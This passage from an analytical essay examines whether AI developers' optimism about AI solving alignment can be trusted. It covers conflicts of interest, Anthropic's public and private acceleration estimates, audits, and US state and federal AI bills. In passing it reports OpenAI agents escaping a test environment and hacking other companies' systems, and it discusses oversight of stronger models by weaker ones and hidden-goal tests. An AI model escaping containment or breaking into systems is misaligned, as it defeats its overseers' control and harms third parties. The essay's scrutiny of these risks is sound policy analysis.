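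There are also signs of more alignment work. OpenAI says it now applies its main alignment methods, including ones that reward honesty and discourage cheating, at more stages of training. Its *Alignment Research Blog* describes practical work on current systems, such as a way to find the most useful conversations for safety tests. Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than Sol. This is good evidence that OpenAI has not left present safety work to future AI, but much weaker evidence that safety's share of the company's effort has grown, since research on capabilities was expanding quickly at the same time.

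### Researchers who became less worried

A few researchers have openly become less worried about AI risk and explained why. Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025, and a month later Dalrymple sharply lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction. Neither was trying to beat a rival or sell a product, so their reasons are easier to assess than a company's.

Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that training on huge amounts of human writing gives models a fairly good understanding of human values. He also thinks developers can recover from many alignment failures, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone. Neither reason depends on an automated alignment researcher.

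Dalrymple's case is less clear-cut, because the results that changed his estimate also made the promise that AI will do safety work more believable. He was encouraged that current models had turned out more aligned than he expected, partly because this makes him more hopeful about using trusted, weaker AI systems to watch over stronger ones. His optimism therefore depends to some extent on AI doing safety work later.

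Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, agrees that the basic methods for supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but says people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He expects many of these methods to fail once models far exceed human ability. Greenblatt thinks the danger depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If he is right, a low risk estimate may stay accurate only while people keep working as though the risk were higher.

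## Conflicts of interest in developers' optimism

Unlike Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso, most of the people who expect AI to help solve alignment have jobs at companies that sell AI.

A person has a conflict of interest when other people rely on her judgement and she stands to gain from judging one way. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict if that company appears in her court, even if she would have ruled fairly. She should step aside without anyone having to prove she is biased. Similarly, a developer's conflict of interest is a good reason to check its claims about alignment, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

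A conflict of interest makes a developer's optimism less informative. Suppose a company would express optimism about automated alignment 90% of the time if its plan were sound, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Someone who gave the plan a 50% chance of being sound, and then heard the company's optimism, should raise her estimate only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. To learn much more, she needs to look at the experiments.

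### What developers stand to gain

The largest conflict of interest is financial. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, made an operating loss of $567 million and had $895.4 billion of computing commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The company has to grow enormously to pay for them, and a long pause in development would make that difficult.

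Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could be the biggest ever, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing for investors that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to rivals without it. If human researchers can't keep that process safe, the plan depends on AI that can. It would therefore be expensive for Anthropic to conclude that automated alignment won't work.

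Optimism helps with recruitment too, since a researcher who worries about AI is more likely to join a company that seems to have a plan. It may also help a company avoid regulation, as MIRI suspects. Researchers have a career interest in optimism as well, because someone who has spent five years on automated alignment would lose both a salary and the value of that work if the approach turned out to be hopeless.

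These interests don't all favour the same message. Investors like to hear that AI is improving quickly, but that alarms regulators. A safety researcher might not take a job at a company that thought alignment was easy. Readers therefore can't tell which way a particular statement is slanted just from knowing that the company has interests.

### Lying, wishful thinking and selection

The crudest possibility is that a company lies. Motivated reasoning is harder to spot because the speaker is sincere. People tend to look for flaws in results they dislike and accept those they hoped for, so an alignment team might rerun a worrying test five times and a reassuring one only once.

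Selection can make AI companies' staff more optimistic than other researchers even if everyone is honest and reasons well. Suppose that 1,000 researchers are evenly split on whether automated alignment will work, and that AI companies hire 40% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists. The companies then employ 200 optimists and 50 pessimists, so 80% of their staff expect it to work, compared with 40% of the researchers outside, although nobody has changed their mind. Leike's optimism may be well founded, but his colleagues' agreement adds less support than it seems to, because people who disagreed were less likely to become his colleagues.

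### Drug trials and railways

Medicine has the best measurements of how a sponsor's interest affects research. A 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Lundh and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. It found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. An earlier version also found that industry-sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

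The amount of industry involvement also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

Drug trials funded by the manufacturer report favorable results more often than other trials. Part of this gap could be innocent, because a company will pay for a large trial only if it already thinks the drug works. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks of a trial's methods did not explain the gap. An auditor who examined only the quality of each alignment experiment could miss a similar bias in a company's choice of experiments.

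*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, found a bigger effect in forecasts when it compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. In later work, they found that forecasters had on average predicted about twice as many rail passengers as turned up. Honest forecasters should overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and should learn from their mistakes, but the cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that promoters were often misrepresenting costs deliberately to get projects approved. That conclusion is less certain than the figures, because officials who approve whichever projects look cheapest will mostly approve ones with underestimated costs, even if nobody misrepresented them.

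Subtracting 28% from a developer's confidence would not make it unbiased. Flyvbjerg could count a railway's passengers after it opened, but nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligence. Cochrane's reviewers could compare sponsored trials with independent ones, but few outsiders have the models or computing power to repeat a developer's alignment research. Both differences probably leave more room for bias in AI. The subject also matters, because drug researchers can count deaths or measure blood pressure, while much alignment research depends on judging what a result means.

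### Insiders and outsiders

If company staff are more optimistic than other experts, either their interests or their better information could explain it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

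Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected it to require a conceptual breakthrough, and former company staff had mixed views. Insiders were still concerned about the prospect, and 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The participants offered several reasons for the divide. Company staff had watched earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be wrong. Some participants also described the selection effect, saying that "deep believers" leave academia to join AI companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. But academics have incentives too. One professor described scepticism as a cultural habit in universities, where people take a lack of criticism for ignorance,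 and a student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot.

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions for some of the results. They asked about automating AI research in general, but someone can be sure that AI will soon do research and still doubt that it will solve alignment. No survey appears to have compared company staff's and academics' answers to the same questions about alignment, so nobody knows whether insiders are more optimistic about it.

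Insiders have so far been more accurate than outsiders about the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also expected little acceleration. Both underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, whose staff had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work.

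### How Anthropic described its own acceleration

METR found this by examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Its findings also provide a rare comparison between what a developer told the public about a risk and what it wrote privately.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic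 thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

According to Chan and Huamani, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

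Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it was not plainly false. But it gave readers a firmer "no" than Anthropic had reached internally, at the number that mattered for its safety policy. That is a small case of false reassurance, and the same thing could easily happen with a claim about alignment. The published evidence doesn't show whether anyone chose the wording to reassure people.

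By October 2026, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Readers can't fully check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

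In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) describes how Anthropic's statements to investors changed within days. An amended prospectus said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, a second amendment said Anthropic had met it, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, Anthropic wrote the threshold, took the measurements and decided when it had met the threshold.

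### Warnings as advertising

Developers can reply that they publish a great deal that hurts them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first but came to value them, because the August one disclosed alarming facts that the company could have kept to itself. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the discrepancy if the company had not let METR see the private version. Many employees who stood to profit from fast progress also signed "Pacing the Frontier".

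A common retort is that a warning about AI also advertises it, since a company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is telling customers that the model is good at hacking. The retort has some merit when the warning is about capability. For instance, Anthropic's announcement that AI was dramatically accelerating its research is both a warning and something a prospective shareholder wants to read. Companies also have a legal reason to list risks in a prospectus, since investors can sue over what it leaves out.

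But if Anthropic's warnings were mainly advertising, its August report should have exaggerated the acceleration, and it did the opposite. Advertising is an even weaker explanation for admissions of failure. Customers have no reason to buy a model because OpenAI lost control of agents that broke into other companies' systems, or because Hubinger said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Such admissions are stronger evidence than a company's optimism, because the company had more reason to keep quiet.

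Developers can also say that they know their systems best. They do have more data, but the acceleration results suggest that insiders can misjudge even their own work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though this does not show that the conclusion was wrong. Insiders have even less of an advantage on aligning superintelligence, because no one has done it.

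Critics have interests as well. A group that warns of extinction may raise less money if the danger recedes, an author needs to sell books, and an academic who has spent years mocking predictions of rapid progress won't want to be proved wrong. METR would matter less if AI turned out to be safe. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it free access to models, and it might lose that access if its evaluations were harsh. Critics' claims deserve the same checking as the companies' claims, although most critics have far less money at stake.

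### Checks that would help

An outside audit is most useful when the company can't control what the auditor publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reader who sees only published reviews can't tell how many a company has blocked. METR had better terms for the later study of acceleration. It kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where redactions mattered, but it worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself.

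Auditors could check more without exposing trade secrets. A second evaluator, with no prospect of future work from the company, could read the redacted evidence and say whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusions. Rules could also require developers to give the same central estimate and range of uncertainty in the public and private versions of a risk report. In August, this would have meant publishing one sentence saying that the factor was slightly below two and might be above it. A legally required audit will do little good if it covers only the public version.

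Researchers could reduce the effect of selection by running an anonymous survey with the same questions about alignment for current staff, former staff and academics. Former staff's answers would be especially useful because they know the work and no longer depend on the salary, though some will still own shares.

Dated predictions would help most with motivated reasoning, because people can't as easily reinterpret a forecast once they have written down what would count as failure. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) quotes one from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Clark will score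 0.16 if that happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 either way. One score could be luck, but 20 or 30 from the same company would begin to show whether its staff are consistently too hopeful.

Clark's forecast is about capability, and developers have published few comparable forecasts about alignment. A useful one would give the probability that automated researchers will, by the end of 2027, find most of the hidden goals that an outside team has planted in a set of test models. The outside team would choose the goals, keep them secret and judge the result. Before the test, the developer would also have to say what it will change if the automated researchers fail.

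## Whether lawmakers and regulators were reassured

Developers' optimism about automated alignment would matter most if officials relied on it when setting rules for everyone. MIRI suspects that the industry uses its alignment work to ward off regulation. If this has worked, there should be evidence of it in testimony, bills or laws.

### What would count as influence

Any of these would be evidence that the promise had influenced policy:

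1. An official cites the prospect of AI solving alignment as a reason to do less.
2. A bill or policy becomes weaker after developers make the promise, and nothing else explains the change well.
3. A rule lets a developer count future alignment work in place of a safeguard it would otherwise need today.

An official's own words are the most direct evidence of reassurance, but officials don't always give their real reasons. A weakened bill is harder to interpret, because lobbyists, elections and the economy also change bills. The wording of a rule can show that officials relied on a promise even if nobody said so, as when climate modellers assumed carbon removal and officials adopted their results.

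### What developers told senators

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, nine months after OpenAI published its first plan for automated alignment. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces his opening statement, which described more than six months of safety testing before GPT-4's release. He suggested that the government license and test models above a capability threshold. Neither he nor the senators who spoke before him mentioned using AI to solve alignment.

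The next month, Altman (2023) answered senators' written questions in *Questions for the Record*. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for the most capable future models, and pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation and banking. When Senator Kennedy asked which tests a model must pass before release, Altman described several kinds of evaluation and an internal safety board, but again did not mention AI doing alignment research.

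OpenAI did not announce its Superalignment team until July, so Altman's silence is weak evidence. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI that December, is better evidence. Mądry explained how his team would track catastrophic risks and search for unknown ones. He listed "improving alignment methods" among OpenAI's other safety work, but did not mention the automated researcher, the four-year goal or the compute pledge. He may simply have kept to his own team's work, but if OpenAI wanted to calm legislators with the promise, it passed up an obvious opportunity.

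Anthropic came closer in July 2023, when its chief executive told the same subcommittee why a company that feared AI would build it. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that "the danger and the solution to the danger are often coupled". He gave three reasons for building AI: the benefits would be profound, adversaries would take over the technology if the United States gave it up, and the best remedies for powerful AI often involve powerful AI.

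Amodei did not use this argument for building AI to argue for weaker rules. He wanted Congress to consider making developers pass safety tests during training and before release, and suggested the tests could measure whether a system might escape control. He warned that strict standards could slow AI development substantially, but said this "may be a necessary outcome".

Part of Amodei's testimony did favour postponing action on long-term risks, including loss of control. He thought they were too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly, and recommended starting with nearer dangers, such as help with biological weapons, as practice. He did not suggest that AI would take care of the long-term risks. But they arrived sooner than his plan implied. Almost exactly three years later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment.

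The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, did not sound reassured. In his office's press release about the hearing, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, he told people to "beware of what it will do" if Congress failed to control AI.

### Why senators rejected a pause

Senators turned down one strong precaution in 2023 and gave their reasons. Near the end of the May hearing, Josh Hawley asked the witnesses about a recent open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Altman objected that nobody knew what would happen when the six months ended. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to meet before training, though he expected a pause would sometimes be necessary.

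Blumenthal rejected a pause, saying that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker said there would be no pause because no one could enforce it. Neither senator referred to future progress on alignment.

Instead, Altman himself reassured the senators. Blumenthal sensed that Altman's willingness to accept rules was "genuine and authentic", and Booker said he believed in Altman's values. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry who testified beside Altman, vouched for his sincerity. Trusting a person can also make legislators less careful, and it is risky when that person's company has so much at stake.

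When Altman next testified, in May 2025, his emphasis had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned a different Senate committee against letting ill-considered rules slow America down. The hearing was about beating China, and most of the lawmakers were friendly and deferential. However, Schatz, Luján and other senators had wanted more than assurances, and had written to OpenAI asking for documents showing how it planned to meet its voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration.

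### Automated research as a danger

Many officials in 2025 probably hadn't heard the promise that AI would solve alignment, so it couldn't have reassured them. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote that frontier developers widely expected automated AI research to be hugely consequential, but that in many other circles the prospect was "almost unheard of". They held the workshop partly to make the idea more widely known.

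The report by Toner and colleagues presented the automation of AI research mainly as a danger. It defined AI research as work that makes systems more capable, so it did not focus on alignment. It warned that automation could leave people with less understanding of how developers build AI and less time to react. Participants disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off, but broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare now.

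Toner and colleagues found that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives officials little information about how far developers have automated their research. They also warned that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside Europe. A developer could use such a model for much of its alignment research without European regulators knowing enough to be reassured or alarmed.

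Britain has done the most to study the plan of using AI to solve alignment. The government funds alignment research at its AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues warned that automated alignment could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong. The government would have had little reason to publish that warning if it were counting on the plan, although the paper is research and does not bind ministers.

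### What the laws and bills require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

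These requirements apply whether or not anyone later solves alignment. But developers write their own frameworks, and a framework could leave a known problem for a later model to fix. Publishing the framework would let outsiders see that decision but not reverse it. An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its framework might approve the decision.

The laws also don't cover some of what happens before release. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken out and hacked other companies.

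The laws' sponsors want more than the laws require. In their September 2026 statement, published by the New York State Assembly, five legislators from the three states asked developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify everyone was following. They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" progress on capabilities. This proposal doesn't rely on a later solution, because the pacing would continue until the solution existed. The word "demonstrably" is a weakness, because convincing but flawed research could seem to meet the condition.

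The Trump administration and AI developers agreed to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The government is due to set minimum standards for companies' internal controls a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone knows what those auditors must check.

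*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | What it would do about present systems | If alignment remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
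| SB 53, RAISE Act | Require published frameworks and incident reports | Developers decide what to do, within their frameworks |
| SB 315 | Add annual outside audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors must check |
| State sponsors' statement | Ask developers to agree on pacing | Pacing continues |
| White House Accord | Commit six companies to safety teams and auditors | Depends on the standards due in January |
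| FRONTIER Act | Evaluate models, without binding safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | The government could refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies | The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these measures appears to let future alignment work replace a present safeguard. The federal bills give the government a way to act if no solution arrives, but the state laws mostly do not.

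These measures could still come too late. Approval before release would not stop a model from escaping during testing, as OpenAI's did. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

Other bills deal with automated research directly. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report an internal model that showed, without prompting, that it could greatly accelerate AI research. A system good enough to be an automated alignment researcher might count as an incident under that bill.

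### Moving resources to safety after a threshold

IFP's August 2026 report has the clearest plan for putting off part of the safety effort. It responds to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which IFP considers too vague to guide policy. IFP found good evidence that developers are automating AI research, but was less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. Its evidence included the April experiment in which Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers. That result makes automated alignment look more achievable, but IFP cites it as a sign that the risks of automation may be close.

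In IFP's version of pacing, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that research. The company could use them to spread existing AI more widely, by serving customers and building applications, or to make further automation safer, through work such as alignment research and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

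IFP does not think developers have automated enough research to justify this yet. It wants measures that would be worth having even if the danger never came, partly because a panicked government might do something worse, such as banning new data centres. It also noted that independent benchmarks had shown no recent acceleration in AI progress, but that reason for waiting has weakened since METR's November findings on Anthropic's acceleration.

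The plan would make policy rely partly on later alignment work, though it waives no present safeguard. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and to be able to subsidise computing power for companies' alignment teams. Most of the plan's 23 recommendations concern information, security and preparation that governments and companies could begin now. But the largest shift towards safety research would come only after a company crossed a threshold, when there might be little time left. That shift would help only if someone noticed the crossing promptly and the new staff quickly became useful.

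IFP's two options for redirected resources create another problem. Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for automated capabilities research, 5% for alignment and 35% for customers. After crossing a threshold, it redirects half of the capabilities share, or 30% of its total computing power.

| Use of computing power | Before | If the company moves it to customers | If the company moves it to alignment |
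|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Alignment research | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Customers | 35% | 65% | 35% |

Either choice would fit IFP's definition of pacing. Both slow the risky research, but only one increases alignment work, and a company under pressure from investors would probably prefer the other. The slowdown would gain time without ensuring that anyone used it to solve alignment.

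A company that moved all its resources to alignment might still not succeed. IFP's rule covers how companies use resources, while the state sponsors' condition covers whether alignment has advanced. Companies can meet a spending target more easily than they can show that a system is safe, but meeting it proves less. CAISI could partly address this in its guidelines, which IFP says should cover how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. It could set a minimum share for alignment now and require a company to stay below the threshold if the research failed. Without that requirement, a company could treat the extra research as permission to continue.

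### Other reasons for weak and strong rules

In the United States, officials grew more cautious in 2026 even as the promise that AI will solve alignment became more believable. This suggests that they were not relying heavily on that promise.

| Period | Developments in automated research | US policy | Main reasons for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI sets its four-year goal | Senators discuss licensing and reject a pause | Foreign rivals, no way to enforce a pause |
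| 2025 | OpenAI sets a date for an automated AI researcher | The federal government opposes state rules | China, fear of overregulation |
| April to August 2026 | Anthropic's agents do well on alignment tasks | Officials restrict new models | New hacking abilities |
| September to December 2026 | OpenAI says it has an automated research intern | The Accord and stronger bills | Incidents, fear of self-improvement |

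This comparison is rough, and the rules might have become even stricter if nobody had promised a solution. But other explanations fit the timing much better.

Fear of losing to China appears throughout the record, from Blumenthal's reply on the moratorium to the 2025 hearing. Hopes for economic growth also discouraged regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the federal government's opposition to state rules to worries that overregulation would hold back AI. International AI summits had meanwhile shifted their focus from safety to investment and adoption. Officials with these priorities could justify doing little without any promise about alignment.

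The hacking ability of the Mythos model changed the White House's approach to AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Administration officials had spent the previous months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. By July, Nolan reported, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn this practice into law.

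Incidents also seem to have moved Congress. Solender (2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Public anger could also push Congress to act, and IFP's worry about a data-centre ban shows that policy experts take that anger seriously. None of this suggests that lawmakers expect AI to solve the problem for them.

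Lobbying by companies is a plausible reason for weak rules, but other groups objected too. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. One point of dispute was a clause that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that overriding so many state laws would make it harmful on balance.

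Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* praised this as unusually quick. By December, Trahan's revised version left stronger state laws in place. That change made the proposal stricter, so it is not a sign of complacency.

Congress is also slow whatever the subject, so a lack of federal law is weak evidence of how worried legislators are. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senator Dick Durbin told the May 2023 hearing that the founders created the Senate to "slow things down".

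The public record can't rule out private influence. Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned conversations with Altman outside the hearing, and a company might make a promise in a senator's office that it would not make under oath. Notes from those meetings, or dated drafts showing which requirements were removed after them, would be better evidence than testimony. Officials could also ask developers which of the risks in their safety frameworks they expect a future AI to solve, and publish the answers.
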